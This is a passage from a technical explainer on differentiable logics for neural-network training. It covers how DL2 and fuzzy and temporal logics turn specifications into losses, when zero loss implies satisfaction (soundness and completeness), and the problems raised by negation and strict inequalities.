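# When zero loss means a logical specification is satisfied

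## What is a logical training loss, and how is one built from a specification?

A logical training loss measures how far a neural network's outputs are from making a logical formula true. Engineers use one when they know something about a network's correct behaviour that its training examples do not convey, for instance that a robot's controller must not steer towards an obstacle, or that slightly brightening a photograph must not change its label. They write this knowledge as a formula, the *specification*, and a fixed set of rules, called a *differentiable logic*, turns the formula into a real-valued function. Training then minimises that function along with the ordinary error. Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, introduced one of the first differentiable logics made for neural networks, also named DL2 (for "Deep Learning with Differentiable Logic"), and stated that its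 loss "is zero exactly if the constraints are satisfied". How far one can rely on that equivalence, in DL2 and in other differentiable logics, depends on the translation rules and on how training uses them.

### Training by gradient descent

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns another list, such as a score for each possible label. Its output also depends on adjustable numbers called weights, usually written θ. Training requires a set of inputs with their desired outputs, and a loss function, which is large when the network's output is far from the desired one. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each weight. Gradient descent changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, computes the slopes again, and repeats.

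Suppose a network with a single weight, f(x) = θx, is trained on one example with input 2 and desired output 6. With squared error, the loss is (2θ − 6)². At θ = 1 the loss is 16 and its slope is −16, so gradient descent with step size 0.1 raises the weight to 2.6, where the loss is 0.64. The next step gives θ = 2.92 and a loss of 0.0256. Each step divides the remaining distance to θ = 3 by five, so in exact arithmetic it never reaches zero.

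The method uses the slope of the loss, so the loss must be differentiable, at least almost everywhere. Isolated corners are acceptable. Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the example of ReLU, a common building block of neural networks that returns 0 for negative inputs, leaves positive ones unchanged, and has a single corner at 0.

### Formulas and their truth

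A formula consists of atoms and the connectives "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). An atom is a statement that contains no connectives, here nearly always a comparison of two real quantities, such as y ≤ 1. Under the ordinary reading, called the *Boolean semantics*, every atom is either true or false. An "and" formula is true when both of its parts are true, an "or" formula is true when at least one part is true, and a "not" formula is true when the formula it negates is false.

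One formula will serve as the running example. A network has two outputs, y and z, and the specification demands

(y ≤ 1) ∧ (z ≤ 2 ∨ z ≥ 5).

Suppose the network returns y = 1 and z = 3 for some input. The first atom is true, with y exactly at its limit. Both atoms about z are false because 3 lies between 2 and 5. The "or" is therefore false, and so is the whole formula. Later sections compute the formula's value at this point under each differentiable logic.

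Some real specifications have forbidden gaps of this kind. Fischer and colleagues trained an image classifier under the rule that the total probability of all labels for people (baby, boy, woman and so on) must be either below a small ε or above 1 − ε, so a total of one half breaks the rule.

### From a formula to a number

The Boolean verdict is useless as a loss for gradient descent because its slope is zero wherever it exists. If 1 stands for false and 0 for true, moving z from 3 to 2.9 leaves the loss at 1, and nearly every other small change also has no effect on it. A differentiable logic replaces the verdict with a number that changes gradually.

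The translation is *compositional*, meaning the value of a formula depends only on the values of its parts. In the running example, the rules first turn the three atoms into numbers, a for y ≤ 1, b for z ≤ 2 and c for z ≥ 5. The rule for "or" then combines b and c, and the rule for "and" combines the result with a. Since each step is an ordinary operation on numbers, the slopes pass back through the steps to the outputs y and z, and from there to the weights. A few rules cover formulas of any length, and a proof about the translation can proceed rule by rule.

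*A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from product logic, a fuzzy logic in which each statement has a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Each atom has a given degree, falsehood has the value 0, and "and" is multiplication. Two atoms with degrees 0.9 and 0.8 therefore have a conjunction with degree 0.72, and raising either atom's degree raises the result.

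The example assumes that the atoms already have degrees, as is common. Slusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification*, observe that DL2 has explicit rules for comparisons, while other logics leave the atoms to an "oracle", an outside rule that supplies their numbers. In those logics, a guarantee about the connectives is useful only to the extent that the oracle's numbers are reliable.

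The logics also differ in which numbers mean "true". A translation's *truth set* is the set of values that count as true. The last row of the table below covers signal temporal logic (STL), a language for statements about quantities that change over time. Its signed value is called *robustness*, which is different from the robustness of networks to small changes of input.

| Translation | Range of values | Truth set | Closer to true means | Value turned into a loss |
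|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 0 upwards | 0 | smaller | the value itself |
| Fuzzy logics | 0 to 1 | 1 | larger | 1 − value |
| STL robustness | all real numbers | positive numbers (some versions add 0) | larger | max(−value, 0) |

Papers that compare several logics often reverse the order of some logics' truth values. *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2024) makes DL2's values negative so that larger values are truer in every logic, whereas *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) treats lower values as truer. From here on, each logic keeps its customary values, and *loss* always means a quantity that falls as truth rises, obtained as in the last column. The function max(t, 0) in that column is the *hinge*, which is zero while t is not positive and grows linearly after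 that. The conversion is imperfect at a robustness value of exactly 0, where the hinge is zero but Slusarz and colleagues count only strictly positive robustness as true.

### Specifications about every input in a region

The running example checks a single output, but most specifications of interest cover infinitely many inputs. Albarghouthi writes them with a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. A counterexample is an input that meets the precondition but whose output violates the postcondition. For the function x + 1, with the precondition x ≤ 0.1 and the postcondition that the result is at most 1, the input 0.1 is a counterexample because it gives 1.1. The specification is therefore false, even though it holds for every input up to 0.

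The standard specification of this kind for neural networks is ε-δ-robustness. Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, define it around a data point x̂ as follows:

for all x: |x − x̂| ≤ ε implies |f(x) − f(x̂)| ≤ δ.

In words, every input within ε of the data point must give an output within δ of the data point's output. For images, distance is often the largest change to any one pixel.

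Ordinary training rarely produces this property. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) trained small networks on pictures of clothing and traffic signs, then ran a verifier, a program that tries to prove or disprove that a property holds for every input in a region. The network with ordinary training had the property in the regions surrounding 0.5 per cent of the clothing test images and none of the traffic signs.

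The usual remedy adds the logical loss to the training objective. In the version that Flinkow and colleagues use, training looks for the weights that minimise, on average over the data points x̂,

prediction loss at x̂ + λ × (largest logical loss at any x within ε of x̂).

The prediction loss compares the network's output with the desired output, and λ sets the weight of the specification. The condition |x − x̂| ≤ ε now defines the region over which the maximum is taken, so it no longer appears in the formula, and only the postcondition goes through the differentiable logic. The maximum represents "for all" because if no input in the region has a positive loss, and zero loss means truth, then the postcondition holds throughout the region. Finding that maximum is a second optimisation inside the first, called the *inner search*. It adjusts the input while the network's weights stay fixed,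 and in practice it is only approximate.

The one-weight network shows what the search contributes. Let θ = 3, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2. An input at the edge of the region shifts the output by 0.3, which exceeds δ by 0.1, so the property fails and a hinge on the excess gives a loss of 0.1. At the data point itself, the loss is zero for any network because the output does not shift.

The weight λ also matters because the data and the specification can conflict. Suppose the specification caps the output u at 5 but the training target is 6, so that the total loss is (u − 6)² + λ max(u − 5, 0). For λ = 1 the minimum is at u = 5.5, which still violates the specification. The minimum is at u = 5 only when λ is at least 2. Minimising the total loss perfectly can therefore leave the logical loss positive, and "zero loss" in this subject always refers to the logical term alone. Flinkow and colleagues choose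 λ so that the two terms have gradients of comparable size. This keeps either term from dominating, but it does not ensure that the specification is satisfied when it conflicts with the data.

### Before DL2

Solvers encoded a formula's solutions as the zeros of a function before DL2 did. XSat, written by Zhoulai Fu and Zhendong Su in 2016, decides whether a formula about floating-point numbers, the finite-precision numbers of computer arithmetic, has a solution. It turns the formula into a distance and searches for an input where the distance is 0, as Ben Khadra, Stoffel and Kunz describe in *goSAT*. Their own solver, which builds on XSat, requires a function that is never negative and is zero exactly at the solutions. It adds over "and" and multiplies over "or", as DL2 does. The distances, however, count steps between the bit patterns of numbers. Fischer and colleagues object that XSat's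 atoms therefore have no usable slope anywhere, which rules out gradient methods. XSat also differs from a training method in that it only searches for inputs.

Probabilistic soft logic was developed for reasoning about uncertain facts in data such as social networks. In *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic*, Bach, Broecheler and colleagues (2015) give each fact a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and each rule a *distance to satisfaction*, which is a hinge. If a has degree 0.9 and b has degree 0.6, the rule "a implies b" is at distance 0.3, and the distance drops to 0 once b reaches 0.9. Their method minimises a weighted sum of these distances, so it may leave a low-weight rule violated in order to satisfy a high-weight one. DL2 adopted the hinge for its comparisons. It allows any mixture of "and" and "or" over real-valued terms, linear or not, whereas Bach and colleagues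 allowed only conjunctions of linear constraints on variables between 0 and 1.

### Why zero should mean true

A translation can look reasonable and still have its lowest values where the specification fails. For example, the second half of the running example, z ≤ 2 or z ≥ 5, could be translated by adding the amounts by which z misses each atom: max(z − 2, 0) + max(5 − z, 0). This sum is 4 at z = 1, where the specification holds, but only 3 at z = 3, where it fails. Its minimum is 3, which it takes everywhere from 2 to 5. Gradient descent would therefore push a permitted output of 1 up to 2, the edge of the forbidden gap, and would leave an output already inside the gap where it is, because the slope there is zero.

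If the logical loss is zero exactly when the formula is true, and the formula has a solution, then every point that minimizes this loss satisfies the formula. Outputs that satisfy the formula incur no logical penalty, so only the prediction loss distinguishes between them.

Because the loss is zero exactly when the specification is satisfied, a search can also use it to recognize a solution. DL2 can search for inputs with some wanted property, such as an image that two networks label differently, and it stops when the loss reaches zero. *Scalable Floating-Point Satisfiability via Staged Optimization* (Zhang, Fu and Ravindran, 2026) explains that XSat likewise accepts a candidate only at an exact zero. A search that stalls above zero does not prove that no solution exists, and the paper reports that XSat has declared solvable formulas unsolvable after getting stuck in this way.

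Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, regard the equivalence as "of little use" because, they say, the loss is never exactly 0 in practice. They add that a yes-or-no criterion can give opposite verdicts on two networks that behave almost identically. The first objection is strong for a loss averaged over thousands of data points, each with its own inner search. It is weaker for one formula at one input, because a hinge is zero over the whole permitted range, so descent can reach exactly zero, which it could not do with the squared error above. Meeting the second objection would require a logical meaning for the values above zero, which the equivalence was never meant to provide.

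## What must be proved before zero loss can count as satisfaction?

The statement that a loss is zero exactly when the specification holds makes two claims, and one can be true of a loss without the other. A translation is *sound* if every formula whose value lies in the truth set is true in the Boolean semantics. It is *complete* if every true formula has a value in the truth set. When the truth set is the single number 0, soundness means that zero loss guarantees satisfaction. Completeness means that satisfaction guarantees zero loss, so a positive loss always indicates a violation.

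### When only one direction holds

For the atom y ≤ 1, the loss max(y − 0.9, 0) is sound because it is zero only when y ≤ 0.9, where the atom is true. It is not complete, since at y = 0.95 the atom is true but the loss is 0.05. Training with this loss pushes down some outputs that the specification permits, and it may make zero loss impossible. Suppose the specification also requires y ≥ 0.95, with the loss max(0.95 − y, 0). Any y from 0.95 to 1 satisfies both atoms, but the sum of the two losses is at least 0.05 for every y.

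The loss max(y − 1.1, 0) has the opposite fault. It is complete, since it is zero whenever y ≤ 1, but it is also zero at y = 1.05, where the atom is false. The slope there is zero too, so gradient descent leaves the violation in place, and a developer who takes zero loss as proof accepts a faulty network. This fault is worse for anyone who wants a certificate, because a loss that is only incomplete can make training needlessly strict, but reaching zero still proves that the atom is true.

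DL2's search for counterexamples relies on both soundness and completeness. Training needs an input that violates the specification φ, and Fischer and colleagues look for one by minimising the loss of the negated specification, ¬φ. If a counterexample exists, completeness ensures that its loss under ¬φ is zero, so the minimum is also zero. Without completeness, the minimum could be positive and lie at an input that satisfies φ. Soundness ensures that every input with zero loss under ¬φ is a real counterexample; the search could otherwise stop at an input that satisfies φ.

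### Two toy losses

A loss that equals 1 for every formula and every output is sound, because soundness only restricts cases where the loss is zero, and this loss never is. It is still useless, because its gradient is always zero and it never indicates that a formula is satisfied. A proof of soundness therefore does not show that a correct network can ever reach zero loss. Similarly, a loss that is always 0 is trivially complete.

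The 0/1 indicator, which is 0 when the specification is satisfied and 1 when it is not, is sound and complete by definition, but it is useless for gradient descent because it is flat. So a proof that a loss is sound and complete shows where the loss is zero, but doesn't show that gradient descent can find those points.

Flat regions also occur in losses that look more reasonable than the indicator. Fischer and colleagues give an example from probabilistic soft logic in which two numbers between 0 and 1 must both equal 1. The logic gives this formula the degree of truth max(x₀ + x₁ − 1, 0), so the loss, 1 minus that degree, is zero only at the solution. At x₀ = x₁ = 0.2 the degree is 0 and stays 0 under any small change, so descent has no direction to follow. The DL2 loss for the same formula, |x₀ − 1| + |x₁ − 1|, is also zero only at the solution, but at x₀ = x₁ = 0.2 it equals 1.6 and falls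 as either number rises. DL2 has flat regions too, because its loss for t ≠ t′ is a positive constant when the two terms are equal and 0 otherwise, which is the indicator up to scale.

Showing that the loss has useful gradients therefore requires a separate argument. Capucci and colleagues propose that the value of a connective should rise strictly with the value of each part, so that every part receives some gradient. The maximum, a common choice for "or", fails this condition because only the larger part affects the result.

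### Four definitions of soundness

Researchers agree on the aim but state several different conditions for it. For DL2, Fischer and colleagues state that the loss at a given input and given weights is zero if and only if the specification is satisfied there. They do not use the words "sound" and "complete".

In 2022 Slusarz and colleagues extended the statement to any truth set. They call a logic sound when a formula's value lies in the truth set if and only if the formula is true under a chosen interpretation. The name is misleading, because "if and only if" already includes completeness, which the same paper leaves for future study. Their version for fuzzy logics also replaces Boolean truth with the "absolute truth" of fuzzy logic, the value 1, so both sides of the equivalence concern fuzzy values. This does not settle whether the formula is true in the Boolean sense, which is what a user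 of the specification wants to know.

A year later Ślusarz and colleagues separated the two directions and changed what counts as true. They define a logic as sound if every formula with the value of full truth is provable in LJ, Gerhard Gentzen's proof system for intuitionistic logic, and as complete if every formula provable in LJ has that value.

In 2024, *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* returned to defining soundness in terms of Boolean truth. Affeldt and colleagues note that the field had no agreed way to state soundness, and that the version of STL designed for training had no soundness statement. Under their definition, a formula must be true in the Boolean semantics if it has the value assigned to True, and false if it has the value assigned to False. The definition does not constrain formulas whose values lie strictly between the two, and it does not require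 completeness.

The formula ¬(5 ≤ 3) shows that whether a logic counts as sound can depend on how soundness is defined. For fuzzy logics, Ślusarz and colleagues translate comparisons by a scaled difference. When r and s are positive, r ≤ s has the value 1 − max((r − s)/(r + s), 0), so the false atom 5 ≤ 3 has the value 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. Negation subtracts from 1, so ¬(5 ≤ 3) has the value 0.25, although it is true. If Boolean truth is the chosen interpretation, this case makes the logic unsound by the 2022 definition. By the 2023 definition, it shows only that the logic is incomplete, and Ślusarz and colleagues prove that Gödel's fuzzy logic, which uses the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or", is sound. The 2024 definition does not apply to the formula, since 0.25 is neither extreme value.

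The one-way definitions can also hold vacuously. A fuzzy translation that gives every formula except the constants True and False the value 0.5 is sound under both the 2023 and the 2024 definitions. The same thing happens, less obviously by design, when full truth in STL is an infinite value that no comparison reaches. Such a soundness theorem is informative only if some formulas of interest attain full truth.

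In the 2026 paper *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, Affeldt and colleagues use "adequacy relative to Boolean logic" for what machine-learning papers usually call soundness. They leave proving this property for logics that include comparisons of real numbers to future work. They use "soundness" in the proof theorist's sense, meaning that whatever a logic's own proof rules derive must hold in its real-valued semantics. For Gödel's logic, this means that a formula provable without assumptions has the value 1. This is the reverse of soundness in the 2023 sense, which goes from values to proofs. A reader who sees the claim "DL2 is sound" therefore has to check which of these theorems it refers to.

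### Truth for given numbers and provability

Once an input and the weights are fixed, every term in a formula without quantifiers is a number, so we can compute the formula's truth from its atoms. Ślusarz and colleagues wanted a language that also includes "for all" and "there exists" over infinitely many inputs. They point out that evaluation is then no longer a decision procedure, so they use the provable formulas in place of the true ones.

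To handle arithmetic in LJ proofs, the paper adds an oracle that decides whether a comparison between two real numbers holds. To prove ¬(5 ≤ 3), for instance, one assumes 5 ≤ 3, and the oracle replaces this assumption with falsehood, which completes the proof. For a formula without quantifiers whose terms are all specific numbers, this gives the same result as Boolean evaluation, because the oracle decides every atom and the proof rules handle the connectives.

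Provability and truth can differ for formulas with quantifiers, because provability depends on which rules the calculus contains, while truth depends only on the numbers. For example, x² ≥ 0 is true of every real number, but proving it for an unspecified x takes further arithmetical rules in addition to an oracle for pairs of numbers. LJ is also stricter than classical logic about existence. It does not in general allow "some input is unsafe" to be concluded from "not every input is safe", since an intuitionistic proof of existence has to produce an example.

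The distinction makes no practical difference for a loss computed at one input. It matters for the formula that begins "for all x", because there a theorem about provability also assumes that the formula's value is exact, which means that somebody has found the true minimum over all inputs. Training only approximates that minimum. The proof that follows therefore uses Boolean truth at given numbers and treats infinitely many inputs as a separate problem.

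### The induction

A proof for every possible formula sounds like a large task, but compositionality reduces it to a few checks. Fix the outputs of the network, so that each atom is true or false and each formula has a value. Call a formula *fully true* if its value lies in the truth set. Suppose a translation meets three conditions:

- An atom is fully true exactly when it is true.
- φ ∧ ψ is fully true exactly when φ and ψ are both fully true.
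- φ ∨ ψ is fully true exactly when at least one of φ and ψ is fully true.

Then every formula made of atoms, "and" and "or" is fully true exactly when it is true.

The proof is by induction on the number of connectives. A formula with no connectives is an atom, and the first condition covers it. For a formula with at least one connective, we assume the claim holds for all formulas with fewer. If the formula is φ ∧ ψ, then by the second condition it is fully true exactly when both parts are fully true. Each part has fewer connectives, so by assumption it is fully true exactly when it is true. Therefore φ ∧ ψ is fully true exactly when φ and ψ are both true, which is the Boolean meaning of "and". The argument for φ ∨ ψ is the same, with "at least one" in place of "both".

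In the running example, (y ≤ 1) ∧ (z ≤ 2 ∨ z ≥ 5), suppose again that y = 1 and z = 3. The atom y ≤ 1 is fully true, but the two atoms about z are not. By the third condition the "or" is not fully true, so by the second condition the whole formula is not fully true either. If z drops to 1, then z ≤ 2 becomes fully true, and so do the "or" and the whole formula. The same argument holds whether the values come from DL2, a fuzzy logic or STL.

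Each "exactly when" combines an "only when" with a "whenever". Soundness uses only the "only when" halves. For example, if φ ∧ ψ is fully true, then φ and ψ are both fully true, so both are true. Completeness uses only the "whenever" halves, so one can prove either direction without the other as long as the language has no negation. In their Coq development, Affeldt and colleagues prove "only when" halves as separate lemmas, called "inversion lemmas" because they work backwards from the value of a compound formula to the values of its parts.

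The induction extends to "for all" statements over finitely many cases, since each is a long "and", but not to those over a region with infinitely many inputs, because no finite formula can list them all.

### What breaks when a condition fails

The two altered hinges for y ≤ 1 violate the condition on atoms. Since an atom is a formula, this is enough to make the theorem false. The table gives a faulty rule for each half of the other two conditions. All losses are between 0 and 1, the truth set is {0}, and a and b are the losses of the two parts.

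| Condition dropped | Faulty rule | Losses of the parts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "And" is fully true only when both parts are | a × b | 0 and 1 | 0, though one part is false: unsound |
| "And" is fully true whenever both parts are | a + b + 0.1 | 0 and 0 | 0.1, though both parts are true: incomplete |
| "Or" is fully true only when some part is | max(a + b − 1, 0) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0, though both parts are false: unsound |
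| "Or" is fully true whenever some part is | a + b | 0 and 1 | 1, though one part is true: incomplete |

The product is also a bad rule for "and" in the running example. At y = 1 and z = 3, the first atom has zero loss, so the product is zero whatever the loss of the "or", and a violated specification appears satisfied. The induction fails because zero loss for the whole does not imply zero loss for both parts.

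The rule max(a + b − 1, 0) is the "or" of Łukasiewicz's fuzzy logic, rewritten as a loss. Yager's fuzzy logic generalises that logic and is also unsound, but Ślusarz and colleagues listed it as sound in 2023. Several of the same researchers found the mistake when they tried to write the proof in Coq. Affeldt and colleagues explain that the earlier proof treated Yager's logic by analogy with the other fuzzy logics, and the analogy did not hold. The Łukasiewicz rule fails only when atoms can have losses between 0 and 1, because two partly false atoms can then give the "or" a loss of 0. If every atom's loss were either 0 or 1, two false atoms would give 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

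### Negation

If the language includes "not", the induction needs more than a claim about fully true formulas. Suppose ¬φ is fully true. To conclude that ¬φ is true, we must know that φ is false, and the three conditions give no information about when a formula is false beyond its not being fully true. In a fuzzy logic where "not" subtracts a formula's value from 1, ¬φ has the value 1 only when φ has the value 0. The proof therefore must also show that a formula with the value 0, or more generally a *fully false* formula, is false.

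For soundness, this adds matching conditions. A fully false atom must be false. An "and" may be fully false only when at least one part is, and an "or" only when both parts are. A negation may be fully true only when the negated formula is fully false, and fully false only when the negated formula is fully true. The induction then proves together that full truth implies truth and that full falsity implies falsity, using each claim to prove the other in the negation step. For example, if ¬(φ ∧ ψ) is fully true, then φ ∧ ψ is fully false, so one of its parts is fully false and hence false, which makes ¬(φ ∧ ψ) true. Ślusarz and colleagues use a similar paired statement in their proof for Gödel's logic, where full truth implies that a formula is provable and full falsity implies that it is refutable. The clause about False in the 2024 definition has the same role.

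The conditions on falsity are also needed. Let "and" be max(a + b − 1, 0), this time applied to degrees of truth instead of losses. The result is 1 only when both parts are 1, so the condition on full truth holds. But the result is 0 when both parts are 0.5, although neither is fully false, so the condition on falsity fails. With the scaled comparison from above, the false atom 3 ≤ 1 has the value 1 − 2/4 = 0.5, and so does its negation. The formula ¬(¬(3 ≤ 1) ∧ ¬(3 ≤ 1)) therefore has the value 1 − 0 = 1, although in the Boolean semantics it is equivalent to 3 ≤ 1, which is false.

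Completeness is even harder to achieve with negation, and for many fuzzy translations it rules out graded atoms. Suppose that 1 is the only fully true value, that ¬A has the value 1 minus the value of A, and that the translation is complete for all formulas. Every true atom must then have the value 1. If an atom A is false, ¬A is true and must have the value 1, so A has the value 0. The translation of atoms is therefore the indicator, which has no usable slope. Any graded translation of atoms would lead to counterexamples like ¬(5 ≤ 3), which is true but has the value 0.25. A signed scale is less restrictive, because both its positive and its negative values can be graded.

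DL2 cannot negate a loss directly either. An exact "not" would have to turn 0 into a positive number and every positive number into 0, and such a function is flat wherever the loss is positive. Before translating a formula, Fischer and colleagues rewrite it so that negation applies only to atoms, then replace each negated atom with the opposite comparison. For instance, ¬(y ≤ 1 ∧ z ≤ 2) becomes 1 < y ∨ 2 < z. The rewriting preserves Boolean truth and leaves only atoms, "and" and "or", so the simpler induction applies without tracking full falsity. But the opposite comparisons also need exact losses. Slusarz and colleagues note that a logic which leaves its atoms to an outside oracle can use the same method only if the oracle also supplies values for the negated atoms.

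## Why is the DL2 loss zero exactly when the formula holds?

The proof for DL2 consists of checking its rules against the three conditions of the induction. An atom in DL2 compares two *terms*. A term is any real-valued function that could appear inside a loss, such as a constant, one output of the network or a sum of several outputs. Fischer and colleagues require only that a term be differentiable almost everywhere in the inputs and the weights. The translation leaves terms unchanged and turns everything else into arithmetic. In the table, t and t′ are terms, L(φ) is the loss of the formula φ, and ξ is a fixed positive number.

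| Formula | DL2 loss |
|---|---|
| t ≤ t′ | max(t − t′, 0) |
| t ≠ t′ | ξ if t = t′, otherwise 0 |
| t = t′ | L(t ≤ t′ ∧ t′ ≤ t), which is the distance between t and t′ |
| t < t′ | L(t ≤ t′ ∧ t ≠ t′) |
| φ ∧ ψ | L(φ) + L(ψ) |
| φ ∨ ψ | L(φ) × L(ψ) |

DL2 pushes negation down to the atoms before translation, so negation has no loss of its own. At the atoms, ¬(t ≤ t′) becomes t′ < t, ¬(t < t′) becomes t′ ≤ t, and negation swaps = and ≠. Double negations cancel. Implication has no separate rule either, because DL2 translates "φ implies ψ" as ¬φ ∨ ψ, as *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) notes.

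### The proof of Theorem 1

Theorem 1 of the DL2 paper states that L(φ) = 0 if and only if φ is satisfied. Fischer and colleagues derive it "by construction" in a few lines. The full argument starts from the fact that no DL2 loss is negative. A hinge is at least 0, and so is the loss for ≠, because ξ is positive. Sums and products of non-negative numbers are non-negative, and the remaining rules only replace one formula with another. The cases are as follows.

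- For t ≤ t′, the hinge max(t − t′, 0) is zero exactly when t − t′ is at most 0, which is what the atom requires.
- For t ≠ t′, the loss is ξ when the terms are equal and 0 when they differ. Since ξ is not 0, the loss is zero exactly when the atom is true.
- For φ ∧ ψ, two non-negative numbers add up to zero only if both are zero, and two zeros always do.
- For φ ∨ ψ, a product of real numbers is zero exactly when at least one factor is zero.
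- For =, < and "not", each rewriting preserves Boolean truth. It also comes to an end, because each step moves "not" onto a shorter formula or absorbs it into a comparison. The result contains only ≤, ≠, "and" and "or", which the other cases cover.

The "and" case requires non-negative losses because a negative loss on one side could cancel a positive loss on the other. Suppose the loss for t ≤ t′ were the plain difference t − t′, without the hinge. In the running example, (y ≤ 1) ∧ (z ≤ 2 ∨ z ≥ 5), take y = −1 and z = 3. The atom y ≤ 1 would have loss −2, and the "or" would have loss 1 × 2 = 2. The sum would be 0 even though z = 3 violates the "or". With the hinge, y ≤ 1 contributes 0 whenever it holds, so the total is 2.

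The rule for "or" multiplies losses, and the product is zero exactly when at least one factor is zero, whatever the signs of the others. The factors must still be non-negative so that the product is too, since it may enter a sum further up in the formula.

Fischer and colleagues remark that other losses for ≤ are possible, and the proof works for any function that is non-negative and zero exactly when t ≤ t′. The squared hinge, for example, meets both conditions, but its slope shrinks to zero as the output approaches the limit, so gradient descent would have trouble reaching zero loss.

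### The running example in numbers

At y = 1 and z = 3, the atom y ≤ 1 has loss max(1 − 1, 0) = 0. The atom z ≤ 2 has loss 1, and z ≥ 5, which DL2 reads as 5 ≤ z, has loss 2. The whole formula is false, and its loss is 0 + 1 × 2 = 2. At y = 1 and z = 1, the atom z ≤ 2 has loss 0 and z ≥ 5 has loss 4. The formula is true, and its loss is 0 + 0 × 4 = 0.

The slopes are useful here as well. Between 2 and 5, the loss of the "or" is (z − 2)(5 − z), which peaks at z = 3.5, whereas the sum of the two hinges was flat across the whole gap. At z = 3 the slope is 1, so descent lowers z towards 2, the nearer permitted value. With step size 0.1, z goes from 3 to 2.9, then 2.78, and the seventh step takes it to about 1.71, where the loss is exactly zero and descent stops. But at exactly z = 3.5 the slope is zero while the loss is 2.25, so descent starting there would not move, although the smallest disturbance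 would start it moving.

Fischer and colleagues tested DL2 on a search like this by asking for a number i with i < −c or i > c, for many values of c. The loss between the limits is c² − i². All runs found a correct answer. In a harder test, they asked for a change to an image of a nine that would give it a different chosen label, with the values of the change increasing along every row. This adds 756 strict comparisons to the formula, and the search succeeded for all nine target labels. When the values also had to increase down every column, for a total of 1,512 comparisons, the search succeeded for only one of the nine labels within 300 seconds. Theorem 1 applies to all of these queries, including those the search failed to solve.

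Minimizing the sum is difficult partly because it adds quantities measured on different scales. Fischer and colleagues give the example of a loss that adds a distance between images to an excess in a network's score. If one term is much larger, descent reduces that term and does little to reduce the other. They therefore use simple conditions on the input to define the search region instead of including them in the loss.

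### Strict inequality

The rule for < makes Theorem 1 true but has a drawback. One example is the atom y < 1 with ξ = 1, the value Fischer and colleagues used in all their experiments.

| y | Loss of y ≤ 1 | Loss of y < 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

As y falls from 1.2 towards 1, the loss of y < 1 shrinks towards 0. It jumps to 1 at y = 1 and is 0 for any smaller y. The smallest possible violation, y = 1, therefore has a larger loss than y = 1.2.

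Any loss that is zero exactly when y < 1 must be discontinuous at y = 1. A continuous loss that is zero at 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on would also be zero at their limit, 1, where y < 1 is false. The same holds for ≠, since a continuous loss that is zero wherever two numbers differ is also zero where they are equal.

The ξ term is constant on either side of the boundary, so its slope is zero there, and at the boundary it has no slope at all. Gradient descent therefore moves y only through the hinge, whose slope is 1 above y = 1 and 0 below it. If y is 1.25 and the step size is 0.25, the next value of y is exactly 1. If the software gives the hinge a slope of 0 at its corner, a common convention for ReLU, then descent stays at y = 1 with a loss of ξ. This is consistent with the theorem, because the loss is positive and the atom is false. But descent never corrects the violation, even though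 any decrease in y would.

A typical smooth output hardly ever lands exactly on a boundary, but some networks produce boundary values systematically. If the last step of the network is a ReLU, the output is u = max(w, 0). When the specification is u > 0, every negative w gives u = 0 and violates it. The DL2 loss is ξ for all these values of w, so its gradient with respect to w is zero and gradient descent can't use it to move w out of the negative range.

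The ξ term contributes no gradient, so an implementer might be tempted to drop it. The loss for y < 1 would then be the same as the loss for y ≤ 1, and zero loss would only mean that y ≤ 1. In the ReLU example, the loss would be zero for every negative w, even though the specification is false for all of them.

In DL2's query language, a network assigns a label to an image when every other label has a strictly smaller score. Without the ξ term, a network that gave all ten labels the same score would have zero loss for both "the label is 3" and "the label is 7".

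The search for counterexamples suffers too, because negating ≤ always produces a strict inequality. The negation of the running example is

(1 < y) ∨ (2 < z ∧ z < 5).

At y = 1 and z = 1, the original formula is true, so its negation is false. With ξ = 1, the atom 1 < y has loss 1 and the "and" has loss 1 + 0 = 1, so the product is 1. Without the ξ term, 1 < y has loss 0 and so does the whole negated formula, so the search would report y = 1, z = 1 as a counterexample even though it satisfies the specification.

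All seven constraints in Fischer and colleagues' supervised training experiments end in a strict inequality, such as a log-probability above a chosen threshold. Whether a value exactly at the threshold passes makes little difference when someone picked the threshold by hand, but it matters when equality has its own meaning, as in a tie between labels. Theorem 1 is about the rule for < in the paper, so anyone who needs the strict version should check the rule in the software they run, whether that is the public DL2 library or a reimplementation.

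Using a margin is often more practical. To enforce y < 1, one can train on y ≤ 0.99, whose loss is continuous. This loss is sound because it is zero only at values that satisfy y < 1, but it is incomplete because it is positive for values between 0.99 and 1, which also satisfy y < 1. The benefit is that if descent stops at the edge of the zero region, where y = 0.99, the strict inequality still holds.

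The size of ξ seems to matter little. Fischer and colleagues found that changing it had no large impact, which is what one would expect of a constant that adds nothing to the slope. Inside an "or", however, ξ multiplies the other part, and there it can dominate. Consider again the network f(x) = 3x, with the requirement that an input within 0.1 of the data point shift the output by at most 0.2. If d is the distance from the data point, translating the whole implication gives

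(max(0.1 − d, 0) + ξ if d = 0.1) × max(3d − 0.2, 0).

For d below 0.1, this loss never exceeds about 0.0008. The violation is worst at d = 0.1, where the hinge in the first factor is zero and only the ξ term remains, so the loss is 0.1 × ξ. With ξ = 1, this is more than a hundred times the loss at any d below 0.1, but it would be 0 without the ξ term. DL2 avoids this problem in training by keeping the condition on the input out of the loss, but a developer who translates the implication literally will still face it.

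### Equivalent formulas with different losses

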